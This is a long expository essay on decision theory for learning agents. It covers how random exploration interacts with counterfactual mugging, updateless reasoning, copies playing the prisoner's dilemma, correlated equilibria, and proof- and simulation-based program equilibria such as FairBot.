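The learners in the table judge an action only by what follows when they take it, given what they know at the time. A more curious agent could find the connection between paying on tails and being rewarded on heads in its records of heads. If Omega foresees the agent's random picks, the agent could rerun its random rule for each past heads as though the coin had landed tails, and would find that it got $10,000 whenever it would have paid and nothing whenever it would have refused. A learner of the kind Chen and Huang designed, which compares whole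 habits after the environment has adjusted to them, could discover the connection even if Omega foresees nothing, because raising p by 0.01 adds $49.50 to the average round. But even an agent that knows Omega's rule perfectly will refuse to pay if it updates on tails.

In policy selection, an agent chooses a policy after brief computation and uses longer computation only as that policy directs. This approach also relies on choosing early, but Nesov's puzzle gives the agent no chance to choose before the coin toss. If the "coin" is a mathematical fact, it isn't obvious what would count as choosing beforehand.

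### A bit the predictor does not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle for logical inductors includes a version of the problem in which the agent acts on both heads and tails and still learns the wrong thing. The trouble therefore doesn't come from the agent having nothing to do on heads.

The agent again takes a five or a ten. This time there is also a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent knows b when it chooses, and the predictor doesn't. If b is 1, the agent gets a bonus that depends on what the predictor expects it would have done if b had been 0. With the same $20 bonus as before, the payoff is

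U = amount taken + 20 × b × q,

where q is the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five, given that b is 0. So b = 0 corresponds to tails, where the agent can give up $5, and b = 1 corresponds to heads, where it may be rewarded for doing so.

Garrabrant deliberately made this predictor strong by using a second logical inductor with much more computing power than the agent's. It can predict when the agent will explore and exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of b. It learns the true bits only after a long delay, so it can't predict today's bit better than chance. In the earlier bonus game, the agent would have learned to take the five if the predictor had been this strong.

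Here the agent learns to take the ten whatever the bit is. If b is 0, there is no bonus, and taking the ten earns $5 more. If b is 1, there may be a bonus, but it depends on what the agent would do if b were 0, so taking the ten still earns $5 more. Exploration confirms the $5 difference in both cases. Without exploration, the four possible policies pay as follows.

| Takes if b = 0 | Takes if b = 1 | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
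|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Ten | $5 | $30 | $17.50 |
| Five | Five | $5 | $25 | $15.00 |
| Ten | Ten | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| Ten | Five | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

Before it learns the bit, an agent that can foresee its own behaviour expects to average $10. Committing to take the five whatever the bit is would raise that to $15, and committing to take the five only when b is 0 would raise it to $17.50. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, meaning that the agent would prefer to replace its own decision theory with another. As in the bonus game, a causal decision theorist can defend each choice separately, but the agent would still pay up to $7.50 a round to stop itself from making them.

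Garrabrant argues that the pattern is common, even though this set-up looks contrived. People who know no secret may still do well to act as though they might know one, despite some social awkwardness, for the same reason that Alice hides her low cards. A company that refuses to comment on any merger rumour, even a false one, accepts a similar disadvantage. Its silence benefits it only when a rumour is true, so if it looked only at the false rumours, it would wrongly conclude that it should have commented.

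Garrabrant's other comparison is poker, where opponents learn to fold to a heavy bet if a player bets heavily only on strong hands. Betting heavily on some weak hands can lose money on those hands and still be worthwhile, because opponents then call more often when the player's hand is strong. Poker fits less well than keeping secrets, because a bluff can win immediately if everyone folds, so a player who bluffed at random would learn something useful about bluffing from the weak hands themselves. Opponents also remember earlier hands, so a player who cares about the whole evening has a causal reason to bluff.

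### Considering an action without updating on the observation

An updateless agent would solve Garrabrant's problem by choosing a policy from its prior over b. Logical inductors have no suitable prior to return to. Universal inductors were an attempt to supply one, but Garrabrant notes that they don't work for this purpose. A few months later, in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant (2017) considered the smaller question of how an evidential agent could evaluate "paying, given tails" without first updating on tails.

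The obvious method gives absurd results. It treats "if the coin lands tails, the agent refuses" as an ordinary statement and rules out the cases where it is false. For an agent that pays 99 percent of the time, the prior probabilities are 0.5 for heads, 0.495 for tails and paying, and 0.005 for tails and refusing. Ruling out "tails and paying" leaves a total of 0.505, of which tails makes up 0.005. The agent would conclude that it could reduce the chance of tails to about 1 percent by deciding to refuse.

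Garrabrant's preferred method makes the agent certain to refuse given tails and otherwise changes the probabilities as little as possible. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the result depends on its direction and on how one takes the limit. In the example, the method moves the 0.495 from "tails and paying" to "tails and refusing", and the coin stays fair.

Keeping the coin fair isn't enough to make the agent pay. If its prior covers only the coin, its action and its payoff, this method leaves the heads cases unchanged, including their expected reward. Paying therefore costs $100 half the time and appears to gain nothing, so refusing looks $50 better, just as it did when the agent explored before the toss and Omega couldn't foresee it. The agent would also have to count Omega's simulation as another instance of itself, one that sees tails even when the real coin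 lands heads, and suppose that both instances pay. Garrabrant suggested a similar step for a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, but found it unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

Aryal and colleagues handle ruled-out cases differently. When their agent observes something, its updating rule carries forward, as a separate term, the expected return from the cases that the observation rules out. Their Newcomb experiment didn't test this mechanism, because the agent had nothing to observe and never updated. To calculate such a term in the mugging, an agent would already have to know that its reward on heads depends on its answer on tails.

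### Learning to recognize a mugging

Decision theorists usually stipulate that the agent has this knowledge, by assuming that its prior matches the description of the problem. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that realistic agents have to learn which decision problem they face. By the time an agent meets Omega, it has gathered evidence about the world, and it needs enough of that evidence to be confident that Omega is honest, that the coin was fair, and that Omega would have paid on heads. Descriptions of Newcomb's problem often mention a long, well-documented record of correct predictions. Demski gives this detail more weight than readers usually do, because without something like it the agent would have no reason to believe the rest of the description.

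The agent needn't have faced the same problem before. Demski suggested in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) that an agent forecasts the outcome of a decision problem by comparing it with similar problems small enough to examine. A chess player, for example, imagines how a game would go after a bishop move and rejects the move if the imagined game ends in a loss. An agent could likewise think through simpler muggings, or watch what happens to other agents that meet Omega. It could also learn from testimony, but it would need experience to know which witnesses to trust.

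This makes the failure of exploration more serious. If the agent has seen only the results of its actions after tails, it will learn from every similar case to refuse. To learn to pay, it also needs cases where the coin lands heads, such as games in which it could commit before the toss and compare its income with and without the commitment. It then has to apply that lesson in a game it hears about only after the coin has landed tails, where every trial of paying will look like a mistake.

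Updatelessness can also stop an agent from using what it has learned. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave equal chances of being born on Earth, where Omega makes its usual offer, and in "Lizard World", where the inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such offers. If the lizards give more than the $4,950 that paying Omega is worth, the updateless agent refuses Omega, much as it would if it thought No-mega likely enough. Demski's concern is that the agent will keep refusing for the sake of rewards in Lizard World, even if it collects overwhelming evidence that it lives on Earth.

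An agent could avoid this with a narrow prior that excludes Lizard World, but it needs a broad prior to learn about worlds its designers didn't anticipate. So it has to update on evidence about which world it is in and how Omega behaves, but not on the coin. Demski doesn't require the agent to get this right the first time, but wants a guarantee that it will eventually learn to pay when it faces repeated muggings with independent coins. Demski leaves open whether any prior broad enough for such learning can guarantee this.

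## Exploration among copies of one agent

A predictor may run a copy of an agent to work out what the agent will do, and sometimes the copy has money at stake too. Demski and Garrabrant describe Newcomb-like problems as cases where the world contains several pieces that are all approximately the agent. The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. Each copy cooperates or defects without communicating with the other, and cares only about its own payoff.

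| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, but two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 3 each. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against a perfect copy. An updateless agent that knows the other player runs its own program cooperates, because it is choosing the program's output, which is the same for both players. If an agent instead explores by trying both actions, what it learns depends on whether its copy explores at the same moments.

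### Separate draws and shared draws

Suppose both copies usually cooperate, and each defects with probability 0.01 according to its own random numbers. When one of them defects, the other is almost certainly cooperating, so on average the two actions earn

defecting: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96

cooperating: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97.

Both copies therefore learn to defect. After that, trying cooperation earns 0.03 on average and defecting earns 1.04, so neither returns to cooperating. Their average reward falls from 2.99 a round to 1.03. Each copy's experiments correctly measured what a lone defector earns, but the other copy was running the same experiments and drawing the same conclusion, so neither could remain a lone defector.

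If a single random draw governs both copies, they always explore together. Defection then always earns 1 and cooperation always earns 3, so the copies learn to cooperate.

Between these extremes, let the copies share a draw with probability q and draw separately otherwise. If both usually cooperate and explore at rate ε, the averages are

defecting: q + (1 − q)(5 − 4ε)

cooperating: 3q + (1 − q)(3 − 3ε).

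Cooperating looks better only if q is above (2 − ε)/(4 − ε), which is about one half for small ε. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 5, the copies would have to share a draw more than about 78 percent of the time.

The threshold is lower for copies that start out defecting, because a lone cooperator among defectors gives up only 1. They learn to cooperate once q is above about one third. When q is between a third and a half, the copies don't settle on either action, because defectors learn that cooperating does better, and once they all cooperate, they learn that defecting does better.

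*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested learners on a repeated dilemma with these same payoffs. The learners used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value. They explored independently, each choosing at random in half of all rounds. After 300,000 rounds, ordinary Q-learners always defected, although they could see the previous round's moves and might have learned to punish defection.

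The new algorithm, Kant-Q, updates its estimates only after rounds in which every agent chose the same action. It therefore compares the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and never learns that defecting against a cooperator earns 5. Two Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate even while exploring independently. A causal decision theorist will object that the algorithm discards the rounds that show what defecting can earn. The result shows that agents can learn to cooperate under this rule, but whether they should ignore those rounds is disputed.

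In larger groups, rounds in which every agent picks the same action become rare. With N agents and m actions, independent explorers all try a particular action that none of them currently favours with probability (ε/m)^N. Bharadwaj and colleagues also simulated a fishery with eight possible catch sizes, where this probability is about one in a million for five agents with ε = 0.5. To solve this, they had the agents agree in advance on a seed, the number from which a pseudorandom generator computes its whole sequence. Every agent then drew the same random catch size each month during training. In the test, 200 agents trained this way kept fish in the lake for all twelve months and caught 120 tons each. Without the shared seed, 200 Kant-Q agents emptied the lake in the first month, catching 20 tons each.

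If the copies share a random seed, their actions match in every round, so Kant-Q discards nothing. An ordinary learner with the same shared draws would see the same data as Kant-Q and learn the same habit. It would keep that habit only while the draws stayed shared, because an agent that later experimented alone would find that overfishing gives it a higher reward.

### When two copies really do share a draw

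Two copies of a deterministic program behave identically if they start from the same state and receive the same input. This includes pseudorandom exploration if they also share a seed. *Can you control the past* describes the extreme case, in which a deterministic AI system and its perfect copy are far apart. If one tries defecting, the other does too, even though no signal passes between them, so neither can explore alone.

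Small differences can make copies of an agent explore at different times. A program may seed its random number generator from the clock, from sensor noise, or from a message identifying it as copy number 2. Copies that share a seed can still diverge if one uses an extra random number, because they then read different parts of the sequence. Garrabrant's agents time their exploration by market prices, and a copy that has computed for longer has different prices, so it may explore on different days from another copy with the same code.

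Copies can tolerate some differences in experience if the designer plans for them. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an exploring learner that, when run twice with the same internal random numbers but separately gathered experience, makes the same sequence of updates with high probability. Ordinary learners have no such guarantee. The owner of a fleet could give every agent the same replicable design and the same seed. An agent that meets a stranger with similar code has much less reason to think that q is above one half.

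### When the copies need to act differently

A shared draw is a handicap when the copies need to act differently. Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, considers a game in which two players get 2 each if they choose different options. If both choose option 1 they get nothing, and if both choose option 2 they get 1 each. Two players who toss separate coins average 1.25. A reader of the post pointed out that perfect duplicates in a deterministic world can't achieve this average, because their coins land the same way. They would average 0.5 by tossing coins, which is less than the 1 each they would get by both choosing option 2.

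Copies of an agent need different information to act differently, and even then they may fail to use it, as in Wei Dai's counterexample to UDT 1.0. Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and lets each choose A or B. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 considers what would follow if the program answered "1" with A, and in particular how the program would then answer "2". If it concludes that copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 did, so both options look worthless. If it concludes that copy 2 would choose the opposite option, both options look worth $10, and it breaks the tie by choosing A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

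UDT 1.0 would succeed if its "mathematical intuition" already included the belief that copy 2 chooses B, but nothing in the theory provides this belief. UDT 1.1 doesn't need it, because it compares the four ways of assigning A or B to each copy's number. Two of these assignments earn $10 for each copy. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way, and each then makes the choice assigned to its own number. Agents with different code might break the tie differently.

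Copies that had to learn this game could explore it in several ways. If a shared draw picks an action, both copies take the same one, and each action appears to be worth nothing. If separate fair draws pick the actions, the copies differ half the time and each action looks worth $5. Once chance has led copy 1 to favour A, copy 2 does better with B, and the two can settle into different roles. If a shared draw picks one of the four policies, the two that give the copies different actions earn $10 every time and the other two earn nothing. This third method gives the clearest lesson, and also the right one in the prisoner's dilemma. It requires the copies to share a draw over policies for the group rather than over actions.

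### A plan that needs everyone

Separate exploration also damages a joint plan that the copies already know. Take 1,000 copies that each depart from the plan with probability 0.001. The chance that all of them keep to it in a given round is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

so the plan is intact only about 37 percent of the time, even though each copy is 99.9 percent reliable. With one shared draw it would be intact in 99.9 percent of rounds.

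The copies may also learn to abandon the plan. Suppose the plan pays each copy $10 if all 1,000 keep to it and nothing otherwise, while any copy can take a safe $4 instead. When a copy keeps to the plan, the other 999 all do the same only about 36.8 percent of the time, so it earns $3.68 on average. The copies therefore learn to take the $4. If they explored together, they would compare $10 with $4 and learn to keep to the plan.

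Making each copy explore less helps, but the exploration rate has to fall as the group grows. To keep this plan intact 99 percent of the time, each copy could explore only about once in 100,000 rounds. An updateless agent that chooses one policy for very many instances of itself has the same problem.

### A few copies exploring for the rest

It seems wasteful for every copy to explore when one could tell the others what it found. If the agent needs 100 trials to judge an action, 1,000 copies learning separately would run 100,000 trials. If they pool their results, they need only 100 in total, and the copies that aren't exploring can keep to the plan.

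*Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) studies how such a team should divide the work. The agents share data about a common environment but don't affect one another's rewards. If each agent acts on the most favourable model that the data still allow, agents with the same data all investigate the same thing, because the rule is deterministic. If there are ten unexplored paths, the whole team may go down the one it is least sure about. Each agent could instead draw a new random model at every step. The agents then spread out, but one that is halfway to a distant goal may draw a different model and turn back before learning anything.

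Their solution, seed sampling, gives each agent its own random seed, which it keeps. The seed determines how the agent interprets the pooled data, so different agents try different things, and each sticks with its approach unless new data give it reason to change. A follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), tested this on cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A separate evaluation agent did better as more agents explored in parallel, and with enough of them it reached a high reward within 20 seconds of learning.

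A pole falls the same way whoever pushes the cart, so what one agent learns about it is useful to all. In the prisoner's dilemma, what a few copies learn can mislead the rest. If 10 of 1,000 copies try defecting against cooperators, they truthfully report a score of 5. The other 990 then defect too, and everyone gets 1. The fishery has the same problem. If one of 200 agents asks for 50 tons from a full lake while the others ask for 10, it gets its 50 and the lake recovers most of its stock. If all 200 ask for 50, they get an average of 20 tons each and the lake collapses.

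For the results to transfer, the explorers have to reproduce the situation the whole group would face if it adopted the new habit. In the dilemma, two explorers can play each other with a shared draw and report payoffs of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Different pairs can use different seeds, so this doesn't conflict with dividing the work. A fishery would need a separate lake whose users all share a seed. A plan that requires exactly 1,000 participants may have no smaller version to test.

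### Learning from simpler versions of the agent

The explorers can be simulated agents instead of physical copies. A comment under the forum post *Musings on Exploration* proposed that an agent built on a logical inductor learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the 5-and-10 problem, and observe the result of taking each bill. The larger agent could then choose well even if it faced the problem only once.

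The reply was that this lets an agent learn from others but doesn't make it explore any less. The usual rule makes every agent in the series explore at rate ε, including the largest. To reduce exploration, the rule has to change as the agents get larger. For example, the nth agent could explore an action with probability 1/n. The first million agents would explore it about 14 times in total, and that total would keep growing without limit with more agents. But the millionth agent would have only a one-in-a-million chance of exploring it.

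Simpler agents are reliable guides to the 5-and-10 problem because each bill is worth the same to them as to a larger agent. They are less reliable when somebody is predicting the agent, because a predictor may be able to compute a small agent's pseudorandom choices but not a large one's. In Garrabrant's bonus game, the small agent would then learn to take the five, while the large agent's own experiments would favor the ten. Taking the five happens to be the better habit there, so the large agent would do better to trust the small agent over its own data, but nothing in that data would show this.

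Simulation does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma either. An agent can simulate two simpler copies playing each other, but it must decide whether to give them the same random seed or different ones. With the same seed, it will observe a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With different seeds, it will observe a payoff of nearly 5 for defecting. Both simulations are correct, so the agent needs other information to know which one resembles its own situation.

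### What learning agents converge to

Demski reported that agents built on logical inductors "more or less" converge to correlated equilibria when they play one another. This notion from game theory describes players who may coordinate through random signals. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. For a player told to take action a, this requires

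Σ P(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

for every alternative a′, where the sum runs over the other players' possible actions b, P is the mediator's distribution and u is the player's payoff. A traffic light works this way, since a driver who sees red expects the crossing traffic to have green. A Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently and none can gain by changing alone, is a special case.

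*Logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda*, a post on the Alignment Forum, contains the proof. A logical inductor's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that on the days when it gives a 70 percent chance that its opponent will cooperate, the opponent cooperates about 70 percent of the time. Apart from exploration, the agent takes the best action given its forecast. Action a was the best response to the forecast on each day the agent took it, so it is also a best response to the average of those days' forecasts. By calibration, that average matches what the opponent did on those days. If this holds for every action and every player, the long-run record of play satisfies the condition above.

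Agents don't need to be logical inductors for the same kind of convergence to occur. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved it for players who switch actions with probabilities proportional to their regret at not having used the alternatives before.

Correlated equilibria can be good for the players. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. The forum post describes two hypothetical inductors with different initial biases, so that one at first refuses to swerve on even days and the other on odd days. Each learns to swerve on the other's days. An agent that explores going straight on the wrong day crashes, which reinforces what it has learned. The two inductors end up taking turns without a mediator. Exact copies could not start this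 way, because they would have the same bias and refuse to swerve on the same days.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one correlated equilibrium, in which both players always defect. Whatever the other player does, a player told to cooperate can gain at least 1 by defecting, so no mediator could get it to cooperate. Demski's claim therefore implies that two such agents will nearly always defect and earn about 1 each. Demski also noted the paradox that agents who consider only the utility of the current decision do worse even on that decision. Agents that care about later rounds might cooperate for fear of retaliation, but the result doesn't cover such agents.

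The proof assumes that, in the long run, an agent's own move gives it no information about the other's move. This assumption can fail when one inductor is much stronger than the other and can predict the weaker one's moves. A commenter asked whether the assumption can be proved in any interesting case, such as when the players are perfectly symmetric. It is false for exact copies that share all their random draws, because if one defects, the other does too. Such copies can learn to cooperate and get 3 each, even though mutual cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium. If they share only some of their draws, the assumption still fails and the theorem doesn't apply, but with these payoffs they won't keep cooperating unless they share at least about half.

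## Commitments that a random action can break

Agents mostly deal with partners who are not copies of themselves, and these partners have to decide how far to rely on an agent that sometimes acts at random. As with Omega's reward, the loss from a small chance of deviation depends on the partner's rule for responding to it.

### Three drivers

Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a simple case. A traveller is stuck in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading faces will give the traveller a lift to town for $100, payable on arrival because the traveller has no cash. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a driver who foresees a refusal won't give the lift. If the lift is worth $10,000, a traveller committed to paying gains $9,900.

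Suppose the traveller has made this commitment but still refuses with probability ε in order to explore, and drivers can detect this too. One driver gives lifts in proportion to the traveller's reliability, and so withholds a fraction ε of them. A second requires at least 95 percent reliability, and a third requires certainty. The table shows the traveller's average gain per trip.

| Driver's rule | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.06 |
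|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts in proportion to reliability | $9,900 | $9,802 | $9,312 |
| 95 percent reliability required | $9,900 | $9,901 | $0 |
| Certainty required | $9,900 | $0 | $0 |

The same 1 percent chance of refusing to pay can cost the traveller $98, save a dollar in fares, or lose the traveller everything. As in counterfactual mugging, the traveller can't discover any of this by exploring in town, where each refusal appears only to save $100.

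Self-interest can produce the first two rules. A driver who cares only about money, and for whom the detour costs $95, should stop if the chance of payment is above 95 percent. If drivers' costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the share of drivers willing to stop equals the traveller's reliability. The traveller then faces the proportional rule, even though each driver uses a threshold. Requiring certainty makes less commercial sense, but a partner that relies on proof would naturally require it, because nobody can prove that an agent always pays if it sometimes doesn't.

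### Using up the tolerance

A threshold seems to suit an exploring agent best because it allows a few random refusals, but it equally allows deliberate ones. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analysed a game in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The robot can either make a $40,000 profit and split it with her or steal the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will do this time.

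If the robot cooperates 99 percent of the time, Alice still expects to gain $18,800 from lending, so the $2,000 cost of checking the robot won't deter her. Bob can therefore lower the cooperation rate further, down to 100/120, or about 83.3 percent, where she expects to gain nothing from lending. But then Alice can't earn back the cost of checking, so she has no reason to check. If she doesn't check, Bob does best with a robot that always steals, so the only equilibrium is one where she never lends.

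Trust can survive if Alice has a milder response. In a second version, she can also lend on safer terms, which halve the profit and limit her loss to $25,000. She prefers these terms once the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88 percent. Bob also earns less under them, so he has a reason not to lower the rate any further. At that rate, a full loan still earns Alice nearly $6,000 on average, and checking is worth the price. Even in this equilibrium, Bob occasionally submits a robot that always steals.

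A partner who sees a 5 percent defection rate can't tell from the number alone whether the agent is experimenting or cheating. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between computer programs, told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that it is unclear how severely a player should punish a partner for defecting 5 percent more often. He said the answer probably depends on the game.

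### Permanent retaliation

In a repeated game, the partner can respond to what the agent has done. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, a player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. This is a strong deterrent, because a defector gets 5 instead of 3 once, and then 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

Now let two grim-trigger players each deviate with probability 0.01 a round. Both cooperate in a given round with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, so the first defection comes after

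1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50 rounds

on average. Half of all such pairs have fallen out by round 35. From then on, they do no better than the copies that learned to defect, averaging about 1.03 a round instead of 2.99. Exploring a tenth as often would make cooperation last about 500 rounds, but at any fixed rate above zero it eventually ends.

Demski finds the same strategy in FairBot, a program with no obvious connection to repeated play. FairBot plays "program games", in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) showed that two FairBots cooperate, using Löb's theorem, which also led the proof-searching agent to take the five-dollar bill. If there were a proof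 that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable.

The outcome depends on whether a program searches for a proof of cooperation or of defection. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a reversed version of FairBot, called RaifBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. By the same reasoning, two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

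Demski's comparison uses a method for working out what such programs do over a series of imaginary rounds. A statement counts as provable in a round if it was true in every earlier round. No rounds come before the first, so every statement counts as provable there and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating as long as its opponent has always cooperated. After a single defection, the statement "the opponent cooperates" never counts as provable again, so FairBot defects in every later round, as a grim trigger strategy would. FairBot's real move is the one the series settles on, so it defects against a program that always defects, despite cooperating in the first imaginary round.

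Demski offers this as an intuition, not a proof about exploration, but it fits how FairBot would treat an explorer. If the proof system is sound, FairBot cannot prove that an opponent cooperates when it does so only 99 percent of the time, so FairBot defects every time. A designer could instead have FairBot look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with at least 95 percent probability. Opponents could then use up that margin by defecting up to 5 percent of the time, much as Bob used up his.

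### What forgiveness costs

Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy than grim trigger. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. After one random defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another random action either restores mutual cooperation or leads to mutual defection. If each player has the same small probability of defecting when the strategy calls for cooperation as of cooperating when it calls for defection, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and receive an average payoff of 2.25 a round.

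They can do much better if each player sometimes responds to a defection by cooperating anyway. If they do this with probability g = 1/3 and each still explores at a rate of 0.01, their average payoff rises to about 2.97, close to the 2.99 they could get by never retaliating.

The price is weaker deterrence. A player who defects once, and then goes back to cooperating, gains 2 immediately. The partner retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g, which leaves the defector with 0 instead of 3. Defecting therefore pays if

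3(1 − g) < 2,

which means if g is above one third. How much forgiveness a player can afford depends on the temptation. If a lone defector got 6 instead of 5, the gain would be 3 and even a little forgiveness would make defecting profitable.

Random defections can also reveal partners that never retaliate. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that tit-for-tat cooperates forever with a partner that would cooperate no matter what, and that a player could defect in, say, round 20 to find out whether it has such a partner. Filan suggested adding random test defections to tit-for-tat, and some extra forgiveness in case the partner is running the same tests. With these payoffs, a player who tests a tit-for-tat partner loses 1 in total, and one who finds an unconditional cooperator gains 2 in every later round. But if the partner plays grim trigger, a player who tests once loses 2 a round for the rest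 of the game.

### A random action that makes a commitment work

In program games, randomness can also make a commitment work. The obvious way to reward cooperation is to submit a program that simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. If both players submit this program, each copy simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Oesterheld (2018) fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain runs deeper than n levels is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε at 0.01, there are 99 simulations on average, and fewer than one chain in a hundred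 runs deeper than 500 levels. The program at the bottom cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate every time. Against a program that always defects, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

Like forgiveness, ε has an upper limit, because it is cooperation that the opponent gets whatever it does. A follow-up paper, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), gives the limit as two thirds for a dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4. If a lone defector gets 5, the limit is one third, the same as for forgiveness.

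The note also shows that ε-grounded FairBot and the original, proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The original requires certainty, and the other program's random action doesn't rule that out, because the action is always to cooperate. Otherwise, ε-grounded FairBot does whatever its opponent does. It is therefore provable that if the original cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot will too, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate.

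This randomness can prevent cooperation with PrudentBot, a different proof-based program designed to avoid rewarding programs that cooperate with everyone. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, with probability at least θ in Oesterheld's version. An ε-grounded FairBot cooperates at random with probability ε, so it defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε. If θ is 0.95 and ε is 0.06, PrudentBot defects, although the two programs would have cooperated had ε been 0.05 or less.

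Ordinary exploration does more damage. Suppose each program also defects outright with probability δ, as an experiment. The first outright action now decides the whole chain, so two such programs cooperate with probability

ε / (ε + δ).

If ε and δ are both 0.01, they cooperate only half the time, even though each explores defection only 1 percent of the time. This is because a long chain has many steps at which a rare defection can occur. Raising ε to 0.2 shortens the chain and restores cooperation to about 95 percent, but it also makes them cooperate more often with defectors.

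### Simulations with more players

Three players can't use ε-grounded FairBot in the same way. If each program simulates both of the others, the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if ε is below one half, the chance that the process ever finishes is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1 percent when ε is 0.01.

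Their solution is to coordinate when simulations stop. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Say ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The first number below ε is in third place, so the program treats the situation as the third round of an imaginary repeated game. It works out the first two rounds by running all the players' programs on shortened copies of the list. With one number removed, 0.04 is in second place, and the programs have only one earlier round to simulate. With two removed, 0.04 comes first, and the programs act without simulating anything, so the process has to end.

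If all the players receive the same list of random numbers, the programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold it to by punishing it. However, in this construction the programs punish any player who uses private random numbers. An agent that explored by tossing its own coin would be punished, even if its experiment was harmless. It would have to explore using the shared list, so everyone could predict the experiment. Oesterheld and Filan considered a player who has to choose a password. If the player chose it from the shared list, everyone could work it out, and security would depend on punishing anyone else who used it.

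Without a shared list, programs can detect a deviation in simulation but can't tell whether it will happen in the real game. One of Cooper and colleagues' examples is a trust game. The first player has $3 to keep or send. Money sent doubles to $6, and the second player either returns $4 or keeps it all. Suppose the second player is greedy 1 percent of the time, and the first player runs one simulation and sends the money only if the result is fair. This is the proportional rule again, and it is too weak. The second player averages

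0.99 × (0.99 × $2 + 0.01 × $6) ≈ $2.02,

which is more than the $2 an always-fair player gets. If the first player runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, the average falls just below $2 and greed no longer pays. But a second player who was greedy only as an experiment would now lose about 2 percent of the first player's business instead of 1 percent. Any response steep enough to deter cheating here is equally steep for explorers.

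With three players, two punishers may also need to act together. In another example, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally, for 10 each, but one who runs off alone gets 14. The other two can hold everyone to 9 each if both hire a lawyer, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. If a pirate defects three quarters of the time, each of the others independently detects it at most three quarters of the time. Both then hire a lawyer in only nine sixteenths of cases, and the defector averages 10.75. The other two could grab gold themselves instead, but the defector would still get more than 10. Cooper and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, programs that only simulate one another can't sustain equal sharing in this game without shared randomness. They also proved that the problem disappears in games where each player's action affects everyone's payoffs separately, because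 each punishment then works alone.

### Trying out commitments

The agent could experiment with the commitment itself instead of with actions that break it. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader announces a strategy and the follower chooses a response after seeing it. The strategy can include probabilities, such as paying 96 percent of the time. Random refusals at the announced rate don't break this commitment, because the follower has already allowed for them.

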